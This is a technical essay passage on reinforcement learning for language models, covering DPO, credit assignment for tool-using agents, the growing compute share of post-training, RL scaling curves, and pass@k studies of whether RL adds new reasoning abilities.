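A real training run may end far from π*. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their account did not explain some regularities in real training, such as reward growing roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses their result in relation to AI safety, adds that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early.

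Reweighting can also change a model more than the formula suggests at first. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference model is correct once in a million attempts. With β at 0.05, the best policy is correct 99.8% of the time. A policy-gradient run would probably never reach that policy, because it would hardly ever sample a correct answer to learn from. The formula describes the intended result of training but not the search for good answers.

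### The same target without sampling

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula to remove the reinforcement-learning step altogether. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But the standard model of human comparisons uses only the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, which cancels. The policy's own probabilities can therefore predict which answer people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy to make these predictions accurate by minimizing

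loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. With β at 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one predicts the human choice with a probability of only 53%. The loss therefore keeps pushing the two apart. The push is stronger for pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round, and in the Stanford team's experiments a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

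DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model or value network, and the policy generates no text during training. In theory it reaches the same optimum as RLHF, provided that human choices follow the assumed model and the comparisons cover enough answers. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as PPO in tests of sentiment, summarization and dialogue.

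Methods with the same target did not always perform equally well. In three tests by Ahmadian and colleagues, DPO scored 66.6%, 39.0% and 61.9%. It beat PPO on both dialogue tests but scored below RLOO on all three. RLOO learned from answers sampled during training, which may have been worth the extra computation even though the reward model had learned from a fixed set of comparisons.

DPO also gave new support to the view that tokens should count as separate actions. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) agreed that PPO was a bad match for a single reward at the end, but proposed changing the reward instead of the algorithm. Each token's reward was the log ratio of its probability under a DPO-trained model to its probability under the reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of responses to user instructions, Llama-3-8B trained with PPO on these rewards plus a score for the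 whole answer reached a length-adjusted win rate of 27.0%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary PPO.

Their theoretical argument compares two searches for the best answer. With A options at each of H positions, a search that sees only a score for each complete answer may have to try all A^H answers. If every token has its own score, the number falls to

A^min(ξ + 1, H)

where ξ is small if a strong model, whose log probabilities supply the scores, finds the best answer likely. With 10 options, 20 positions and ξ = 3, that is 10,000 attempts instead of 10^20. The comparison exaggerates the benefit for a pretrained model, which does not start its search from nothing. It also requires a good score for every token, which human comparisons of whole answers do not directly provide.

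### What RLHF had not shown

By late 2023, researchers had reason to ask what RLHF's success showed about reinforcement learning. Practitioners described RLHF as a single-step task, and DPO could optimize the same objective with an ordinary supervised loss. In *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF*, a post from around October 2023 in the Interconnects newsletter, Nathan Lambert wrote that RLHF treats each completion as one action. The algorithm therefore had no sequence of actions for learning long-term credit assignment. Lambert thought that training over whole conversations might change this, but that waiting for people to reply would slow training almost to a halt.

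*LMRL Gym*, a set of test tasks published in November 2023, similarly observed that most research on reinforcement learning for language models had optimized single responses, perhaps because they are much easier to evaluate. Judging a conversation properly requires costly studies with human participants. In February 2024, *ArCHer* argued that single-step methods cannot learn strategies that play out over several turns, and trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with a method designed for multi-turn tasks.

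Mischa Panchenko made the objection most bluntly in *RLHF without RL*, a blog post presented at a machine-learning conference in May 2024. Panchenko's answer to whether RLHF was really online reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from fresh experience, was "No, it is not." Besides pointing to the single step, Panchenko argued that the training brought in no new information, because the model generated the answers itself and the rewards came from a network fitted to comparisons that people had already made. Panchenko expected planning and search to become useful where a model acts in a real environment, for example by using tools.

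All four were written before OpenAI released o1. (Karpathy's complaint in August 2024 that RLHF was "barely" reinforcement learning was mainly about the reward, not the number of steps.) Their reasoning was sound but limited. RLHF had not tested whether reinforcement learning could teach long sequences of decisions, so its success was not evidence for or against this.

### Reasoning models kept the single step

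Checkable rewards did not change this structure. R1-Zero also received one reward for each answer. Its training was in one respect closer to a bandit than InstructGPT's, because GRPO, unlike PPO, gives every token in an answer the same advantage. GRPO's baseline is also nearly the same as RLOO's. For a group of G answers,

reward − mean of the others = G/(G − 1) × (reward − mean of the whole group)

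In the earlier example of four attempts to add up the primes below 20, RLOO would give the correct answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −0.33. Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO would give them +0.75 and −0.25, which differ from RLOO's values only in scale.

A single action came to contain much more text. The dialogue models that Ahmadian and colleagues trained wrote about 16 to 104 tokens per answer, depending on the method, while R1-Zero could write tens of thousands. In an answer that long, a model can choose an approach, find a mistake, go back and try something else, which is a long sequence of decisions in the everyday sense. Appending a token is still deterministic, but the token affects everything the model writes afterwards, and an unpromising approach chosen early may keep it from reaching the right answer thousands of tokens later.

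The reduction to a bandit was therefore correct, but it was little help in predicting what the training could achieve. The same reduction works for any puzzle with predictable moves and a reward at the end. For example, a complete list of turns that solves a Rubik's cube can be treated as one action, but the cube is still just as hard to solve. Whether one reward per answer is enough depends much more on how often the model finds a solution and how many attempts it can make.

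### Agents that act more than once

An agent that uses tools faces a different problem. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a rollout as a series of turns in which the model reasons, takes an action such as a search, and receives an observation from outside. The state is the question plus everything that has happened so far. The results of a search or a program's tests are available only after the model acts, so it can't choose all its actions in advance. The observations also supply the new information that Panchenko found missing from RLHF.

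Developers have nonetheless trained many agents with GRPO and one reward per rollout. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that GRPO then uses the average reward from the start of the task as the baseline for every step, even though the chance of success changes along the way. Suppose an agent that succeeds 20% of the time finds a document that raises its chance to 90%, then misreads it and fails. GRPO gives every token in the rollout an advantage of −0.2, before dividing by the standard deviation. A baseline that tracked the agent's current chance of success would give the search +0.7 and the misreading −0.9.

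The problem grows with the length of the rollout. In May 2026, Cursor reported that rollouts for its programming model could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that the final reward was a noisy signal of where something had gone wrong. In its example, a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and carries on with hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward. If it lowered the chance of success from 60% to 58%, detecting the drop would take roughly 10,000 rollouts, half with the mistake and half without. Detecting a drop from 60% to 30% would take about 40.

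Cursor gives the model feedback at the point of the mistake. If the model calls an unavailable tool, Cursor inserts a short reminder listing the available tools into the text just before the bad call. With the reminder added, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and valid ones a higher probability. Cursor then trains the model without the reminder towards those probabilities, for that turn only. This is a form of on-policy distillation in which the model with the reminder is the teacher. Reinforcement learning on the whole rollout continues alongside it. Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication, but did not report how much it contributed on its own.

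### How much does finer credit help?

In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much finer credit helps agents that search through documents. They trained two Qwen3 models that could already reason at length on questions that required several linked documents, with up to 60 tool calls per attempt. One version used GRPO with a reward for the correct final answer. The other added a separate credit for each tool call.

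To compute that credit, they kept a frozen copy of the starting model and checked after each call how probable it found the correct answer, given the transcript so far. If d is the remaining gap, measured as the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant, then

credit for a call = log(d before the call / d after the call)

A call that halves the gap gets a credit of 0.69, and one that adds nothing gets zero. These credits add up to the log ratio of the first gap to the last, so the agent can't increase its total by making pointless searches. A search often only lists links, and the decisive evidence appears when the agent opens one, so the trained version averages the credit over a call and the next two. This averaging partly weakens the protection against pointless searches.

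The scores below are averages over four tests of difficult research questions:

| Training | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| GRPO, reward for the final answer | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| GRPO plus credit for each call | 34.0 | 38.1 |

The final reward alone more than doubled the smaller model's score and nearly doubled the larger one's, accounting for about three quarters of the total improvement in each case. An update that treated dozens of decisions as a single action could therefore still improve those decisions. Crediting individual calls added 4.5 and 5.6 points and made learning faster, so the coarse update had missed some of the possible improvement.

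Finer credit can also lower scores. When Tao and colleagues spread the credit over too many later calls, the 4B model scored 28.9 on one of the tests, below the 30.0 it reached with GRPO alone. Each variation was trained only once, so small differences may be chance. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between scoring the whole rollout, which is coarse, and comparing individual steps, which is noisy. It mixes the two at each step, depending on how improbable the response was under the model, and reports higher success rates than competing methods on simulated household tasks and online shopping.

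The method in *TRACE* also needs a short, known answer whose probability it can track. A programming task usually has many correct solutions, most of which nobody has written down. Cursor's hints avoid that requirement, but a person or another model first has to identify the mistake and what would have been better.

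## What did reinforcement learning's small share of compute show?

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, reinforcement learning used about 1.6% as much computation as pretraining. The small share mainly showed that developers had little reason to use more then, because short runs already brought large gains and in longer runs the learned reward soon stopped being a reliable guide to quality. Nobody had published a long run on problems with checkable answers, so the small share could not show how well one would work. Developers have raised the share quickly since late 2024, and at Cursor the training that follows pretraining now takes more computation than pretraining did. The extra computation has produced large improvements, but each further improvement requires multiplying the computation again, and researchers disagree about the size of the multiple.

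### A bargain in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues reported the compute for their largest model in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations.

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

The figure of 60 overstates the compute used for reinforcement learning, because OpenAI mixed ordinary next-token updates into the run to stop the model from getting worse at standard language tests.

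Ouyang and colleagues found the small share of compute encouraging. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The researchers concluded that spending more on this kind of training was, for the moment, a better investment than training larger models, at least for the requests OpenAI's customers sent.

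In December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues reached a similar view in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed ways to improve a finished base model and estimated how much extra pretraining compute would have brought the same improvement. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training. For InstructGPT they estimated 0.31%, about a fifth of what OpenAI's own figures imply. InstructGPT's gain in following instructions was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in pretraining compute, although it showed no gain on many standard language tests. The researchers expected improvements that need little compute to continue, but did not know how the benefits would change with more training compute.

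*LIMA*, published by Zhou and colleagues in May 2023, offered a different argument for keeping this stage small. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (the training that turns a base model into an assistant) mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a developer had little to gain from a long alignment stage. But *LIMA* tested how well a model answers ordinary requests. It did not test whether practice on checkable problems could make a model better at solving them.

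Hardly anyone before 2024 seems to have argued explicitly that reinforcement learning would stay small because its share of compute was small. LeCun's cake analogy gave it the smallest part, but his reason was that each sample carries little information. People seem to have mostly constructed the argument from compute share in hindsight, after the share had begun to rise.

### Had anyone tried more?

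A small share could mean that developers had tried more reinforcement learning and found it useless, or that they had never tried more. Which explanation applies depends on the reward.

Researchers had tried to scale up reinforcement learning with learned rewards, but the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured limited how long runs could be in practice.

Published attempts at reinforcement learning with checkable rewards used very little compute. Havrilla and colleagues ran PPO on fine-tuned Llama-2 models, which reached their best accuracy after about 60,000 sampled solutions. At a generous 500 tokens per solution, that is 30 million tokens, while Meta had pretrained Llama-2 on 2 trillion. Even allowing for the extra networks that PPO needs, reinforcement learning would have used well under 0.1% as much compute as pretraining.

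These runs were small because weak models practising on grade-school problems had stopped improving. Their low share of compute followed from the other doubts, so treating it as a further reason for pessimism would count those doubts twice.

A share of total spending also doesn't measure the return on the next dollar. A company that spends 2% of its budget on something very profitable should usually spend more on it.

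### How the share grew

Developers rarely publish a full breakdown, and the available figures do not all measure the same thing:

| Model | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Reinforcement learning to pretraining, in operations | 1.6% |
| o1 (2024) | Reasoning training to GPT-4o's pretraining, outside estimate | probably under 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | Reinforcement learning to pretraining, in processor-hours | 3.75% |
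| Grok 4 (July 2025) | Reinforcement learning to pretraining, from a launch chart | about 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | All post-training to pretraining, in cost | above 10% |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | All post-training to pretraining | above 100% |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | Further training and reinforcement learning to the rest | about 570% |

Post-training here means everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning.

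The estimate for o1 comes from Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, which also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. DeepSeek's figure is firmer. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 hours on H800 processors. The paper's figures imply that pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 2.7 million hours. The paper also reports that reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

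The evidence that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining is a chart in xAI's launch video. Ord wrote in *How Well Does RL Scale?* in October 2025 that the chart suggests this. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point.

Cursor's case is unusual because the company builds on base models that others have pretrained. Digital Applied's guide *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, and that post-training then used more compute than pretraining. For Composer 2.5, which starts from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. Not all of that 85% can count as reinforcement learning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a substantial stage of further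 next-token training on code, before reinforcement learning began, for an earlier model built on the same base.

The largest laboratories disclose less. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning. Neither statement gives reinforcement learning's share of the total.

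### Why counting operations understates the cost

During pretraining, a model processes all the tokens of a text at once, because the text already exists. When it writes a rollout, it must generate tokens one at a time. The processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. Rollouts also vary in length, so some processors sit idle while others finish the longest ones.

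The effect on cost follows from a formula that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use to estimate what training runs cost:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per processor-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a processor's peak speed that training achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, which suggests the true figure is uncertain.

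Take 10^24 operations on an H800, whose peak speed is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, at $2 an hour:

| Utilization | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (pretraining) | 1.1 million | $2.2 million |
| 10% (reinforcement learning) | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| 3% (reinforcement learning, pessimistic) | 9.4 million | $19 million |

R1-Zero's 3.75% was a ratio of processor-hours, so its share of operations was probably smaller. If pretraining ran about 2.3 times as efficiently as reinforcement learning (the ratio between the midpoints of the ranges in the main text), reinforcement learning used about 1.6% as many operations as pretraining, the same share as InstructGPT's. This rough comparison suggests that R1-Zero's share of compute did not set it apart from earlier work. But DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took roughly ten times as many operations as GPT-3's, so R1-Zero used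 about ten times as many operations for reinforcement learning as InstructGPT did, and it trained on a different kind of reward.

These shares exclude the experiments that come before the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion in research computing went to the final training of released models. Reinforcement learning also needs its own experiments, which people outside the large companies are finding harder to afford. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compares access to complete, frontier-level post-training with access to pretraining at the start of 2023.

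### More training on nearly the same base

The simplest evidence that the added compute pays comes from models whose pretraining was almost equally good. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text, and, as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on reinforcement learning. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, something after pretraining must explain most of the difference. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists OpenAI models by their loss and their score on Anthropic's index of general capability:

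| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with hardly any change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but gained only 10 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

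Part of the improvement comes from the long reasoning that o1 and o3 write before they answer, and the table doesn't separate this part from what the models learned.

The pace of progress gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change came in about April 2024, some months before o1 appeared. Epoch AI says only that it roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Others had attributed Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with its research. nostalgebraist suggested that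 each company might instead have sped up once, when it began large-scale reasoning training, but two companies are too few to settle the question.

### A curve with a ceiling

Before committing to a large run, a developer needs to know what it will achieve. Pretraining has had such forecasts since 2020, in the form of scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small runs and extended to larger ones. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, from Meta and several universities, provided the first large study of this kind for reinforcement learning on language models, using more than 400,000 processor-hours. Its formula is

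R − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the share of correct answers after C units of compute, R₀ is the share before training, and A is the ceiling that R approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. B controls how steeply the curve climbs. The curve looks like a stretched S when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Suppose a model starts at 25%, has a ceiling of 61% and reaches its midpoint after 5,000 processor-hours, with B equal to 1:

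| Processor-hours | Share of possible gain | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 20% | 32.2% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 43.0% |
| 20,000 | 80% | 53.8% |
| 80,000 | 94% | 58.9% |
| 320,000 | 98% | 60.4% |

The first two fourfold increases add 10.8 points each, the next adds about 5, and the last adds less than 2. Anyone who saw only the first part of the curve would take it for a straight line. OpenAI's plot for o1 also looked like a straight line, and Ord presumes it shows the middle of a larger S-curve.

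The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it every 100 updates on 1,000 held-back problems, with the model answering each one 16 times. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of their longest run and extended it to 100,000. The second half of the run followed the prediction closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. The team left roughly the first 1,500 hours out of the fits because including them made the fits less stable.

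Different training methods had different ceilings. Computing the network's last layer in a more precise number format reduced the mismatch between the generating and training programs and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing *DAPO*'s clipped objective with GSPO or the related method CISPO also raised it considerably. The order of the questions, the penalty for long answers and the way of normalizing advantages mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. ScaleRL, which combined the best choices, had a ceiling of 61%, higher than those of the DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax recipes that the team compared.

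Some methods that led at small budgets finished lower at large ones, so a researcher who saw a run level off in 2023 could not tell whether reinforcement learning had reached its limit or only that recipe had. These results also give no reason to expect unlimited progress. The formula holds for one model and one set of training problems, and more compute cannot lift a run above its ceiling, though a larger model did reach a higher ceiling.

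The forecasts extended two or three times beyond the data they were fitted to. They also concerned new problems of the same kind as the training problems, which is the easiest case.

### Two studies from October 2026

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why such curves appear. In their theory, a model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning gradually shifts probability towards strategies that earn rewards. They showed that both the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute can approximate this process over a limited range.

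A very simple case shows where an S-shape can come from. Suppose a single parameter controls whether a model picks a strategy that works, and it currently does so with probability p. Policy-gradient training then raises p at a rate proportional to

p² × (1 − p)²

At a 50% success rate, this is 0.0625. At 5% it is about 0.0023, so learning is nearly 28 times slower because the model rarely succeeds. Learning is equally slow at 95%, where the model rarely fails. Towards the end, the failure rate falls in inverse proportion to the amount of training. ScaleRL's curve approaches its ceiling in the same way when B is 1.

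Cheng and colleagues also tested how well curves fitted early in training predicted later results. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They also trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the mathematics problems. The reliability of the predictions depended on the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test. A developer who can forecast a model's progress in mathematics may therefore not be able to forecast its progress in other subjects.

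In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for scaling laws in two video games instead of language models. They first worked out how the best batch size and learning rate change with the compute budget, then used those settings for each new model size, whereas Henderson and colleagues had enlarged a policy network and kept the old settings. The best model size grew by a factor of about 2.7 for every tenfold increase in compute.

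The agents' average game scores were hard to forecast, because rewards in a game don't rise smoothly with skill. The team therefore had every pair of agents play the same set of levels and counted which agent scored higher on each. It converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used for ranking chess players:

Elo = a + d × log₁₀(compute)

The constant d was 241 in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute of another would beat it on about 80% of levels. The formula predicted ratings well for runs with up to 100 times more compute than those it was fitted to, a much larger extrapolation than anyone has shown for language models.

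In Craftax, the harder game, the best model size sometimes shrank as compute increased. The team links this to a known problem called ray interference, in which an agent improving at one skill learns less about the others. The team also doubts that scaling laws exist for every reinforcement-learning task.

### Ten thousand times the training

The gains from more compute can be predictable but still small for the amount used. Ord compared two ways of using more compute on a reasoning model: training it longer with reinforcement learning, or letting the finished model write more tokens on each question, which is called inference scaling.

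OpenAI's announcement of o1 charted accuracy on AIME against training compute and against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the spacing showed that both covered about a hundredfold increase. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with a hundred times more inference, and from about 33% to 66% with a hundred times more training. The training line was roughly half as steep, so the same gain would take twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match a hundredfold increase in inference.

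The estimate is sensitive to rounding. Accuracy rose 33 points per hundredfold increase in training, so a 60-point rise would take about 4,300 times as much training. Ord checked the estimate against a later OpenAI chart, on which accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold from early o1 to o3. At that rate, a 60-point rise would take about 7,400 times as much. The exact number hardly affects Ord's conclusion, since any of these factors is far larger than 100.

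Such increases added little to total compute because reinforcement learning had started so small. If o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as pretraining and o3's used 10%, the tenfold increase raised the total by only 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, and after that the total grows almost as fast as reinforcement learning.

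Ord also estimated that reinforcement learning would need a million times more compute to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which had required about 100 times more pretraining. The estimate drew on earlier research suggesting that 1,000 times more inference achieves about the same. Ord linked this inefficiency to how little information each reward carries, and in October 2025 expected at most one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. After that, gains would have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which a company pays for every time someone uses the model.

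### Could better training change the slope?

In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agreed that letting a model think longer is often cheaper than training it more, provided the model can already solve the task at all. But it argued that reinforcement learning also lets models solve some tasks they couldn't have solved before, however long they thought.

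Epoch AI thought the figure of 10,000 rested on too little data. Ord had read slopes from a few points on charts without numbers, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Better methods can also change the slope, as in the ScaleRL experiments, where the new recipe's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. Because the multiple depends on the slope through an exponent, doubling the slope would reduce 10,000 to 100, and reinforcement learning would then match inference. Epoch AI did not conclude that it does, because the ScaleRL runs were much smaller than OpenAI's. It also noted that OpenAI had little need to use its reinforcement-learning compute efficiently while that was a small part of the total.

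Its other objection was the cost of long reasoning, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to do the same, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that this kind of cost generally falls five- to tenfold per year, but warned that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

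Epoch AI's objections weaken Ord's number more than his underlying point. If returns follow the logarithm of compute, each equal gain requires multiplying the compute again, whatever the slope, and ScaleRL's curve also flattens. But Ord's forecast that cheap scaling was nearly over assumed that training methods would stay about as efficient as they were for o1 and o3, and those methods have since improved.

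Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 show what further training could still achieve on an unchanged base. Both started from the same Kimi K2.5 model:

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 79.8% |
| CursorBench 3.1, harder tasks | 52.2% | 63.2% |

Cursor changed the methods, tasks and amount of training between the two, so the gains do not measure the return on compute alone.

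Researchers have not settled how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that scaling laws for pretraining leave out what happens afterwards, while those for reinforcement learning take the starting model as given. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* provides limited evidence on the question. Cursor gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model different amounts of further next-token training on code, then the same reinforcement-learning run. The better a copy predicted code beforehand, the higher the reward it reached, so more pretraining made the same amount of reinforcement learning more productive. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute.

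## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing abilities. On mathematics problems, training usually makes a model much more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and it often makes some rare solutions disappear. On a few tasks where the starting model almost never succeeds, training instead lets it solve more problems. The older doubts about exploration persist in this debate. The disagreement is partly about what "new" means, because a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so no solution is strictly new to it.

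### The pass@k test

If reinforcement learning taught a model to solve new problems, the trained model should solve problems that the starting model fails however many times it tries. Researchers approximate this test by comparing the two models' pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. At k = 1, this measures how reliable a model is, and at k = 1,000, the range of problems it can solve at all. If the starting model overtakes the trained one as k grows, training may only have increased how often the model finds solutions it could already produce.

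Suppose a test has two problems. The starting model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training strengthens the method that works on A, and the model begins to use that method on B too, where it fails. The trained model then solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B.

| Attempts | Starting model, A | Starting model, B | Starting model, average | Trained model, average |
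|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 76% | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 28% | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning nearly triples the score on a single attempt, but the starting model scores higher when both models get seven or more attempts. Someone who wants one answer would still prefer the trained model.

### The base models catch up

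Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B to versions of the same models trained by GRPO with rewards for correct answers. They used six sets of problems and between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models overtook them on every set as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Results were similar in the other two areas.

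They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

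Pass@256 fell even on the training problems. The losses were much smaller than the gains in pass@1, but they grew steadily during training.

Lucky guesses could distort such a comparison. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the 12 of 30 AIME 2024 problems that the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the pattern remained. They also read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had at least one sound solution in five of the six clear cases, and the trained model in four of six.

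In one comparison on all 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. For two of the problems, Yue and colleagues also checked how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. They were about as probable as the base model's own most typical answers. Two problems are a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the other findings.

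The test can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers scored well above its base model at every k. Changing the reinforcement-learning algorithm made little difference, and sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 raised pass@128 only slightly. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's outputs as random as the base model's, it still fell behind at large k, so reduced variety explains only part of the loss. They left open whether much longer training, or training agents over many steps, would change the result.

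### Longer training

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, reported that longer training did widen the range of problems a model could solve, particularly on tasks where it had started badly. The team used many kinds of puzzles as well as mathematics to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Like DeepSeek with R1-Zero, they periodically reset the reference model for the KL penalty.

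In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested the *ProRL* models with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per mathematics problem and 16,384 for some puzzles. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on *ProRL*. Of about 3,400 questions, the second version of the model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Only nine of the 48 were mathematics problems.

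Some of this turnover is chance, since a model that solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one.

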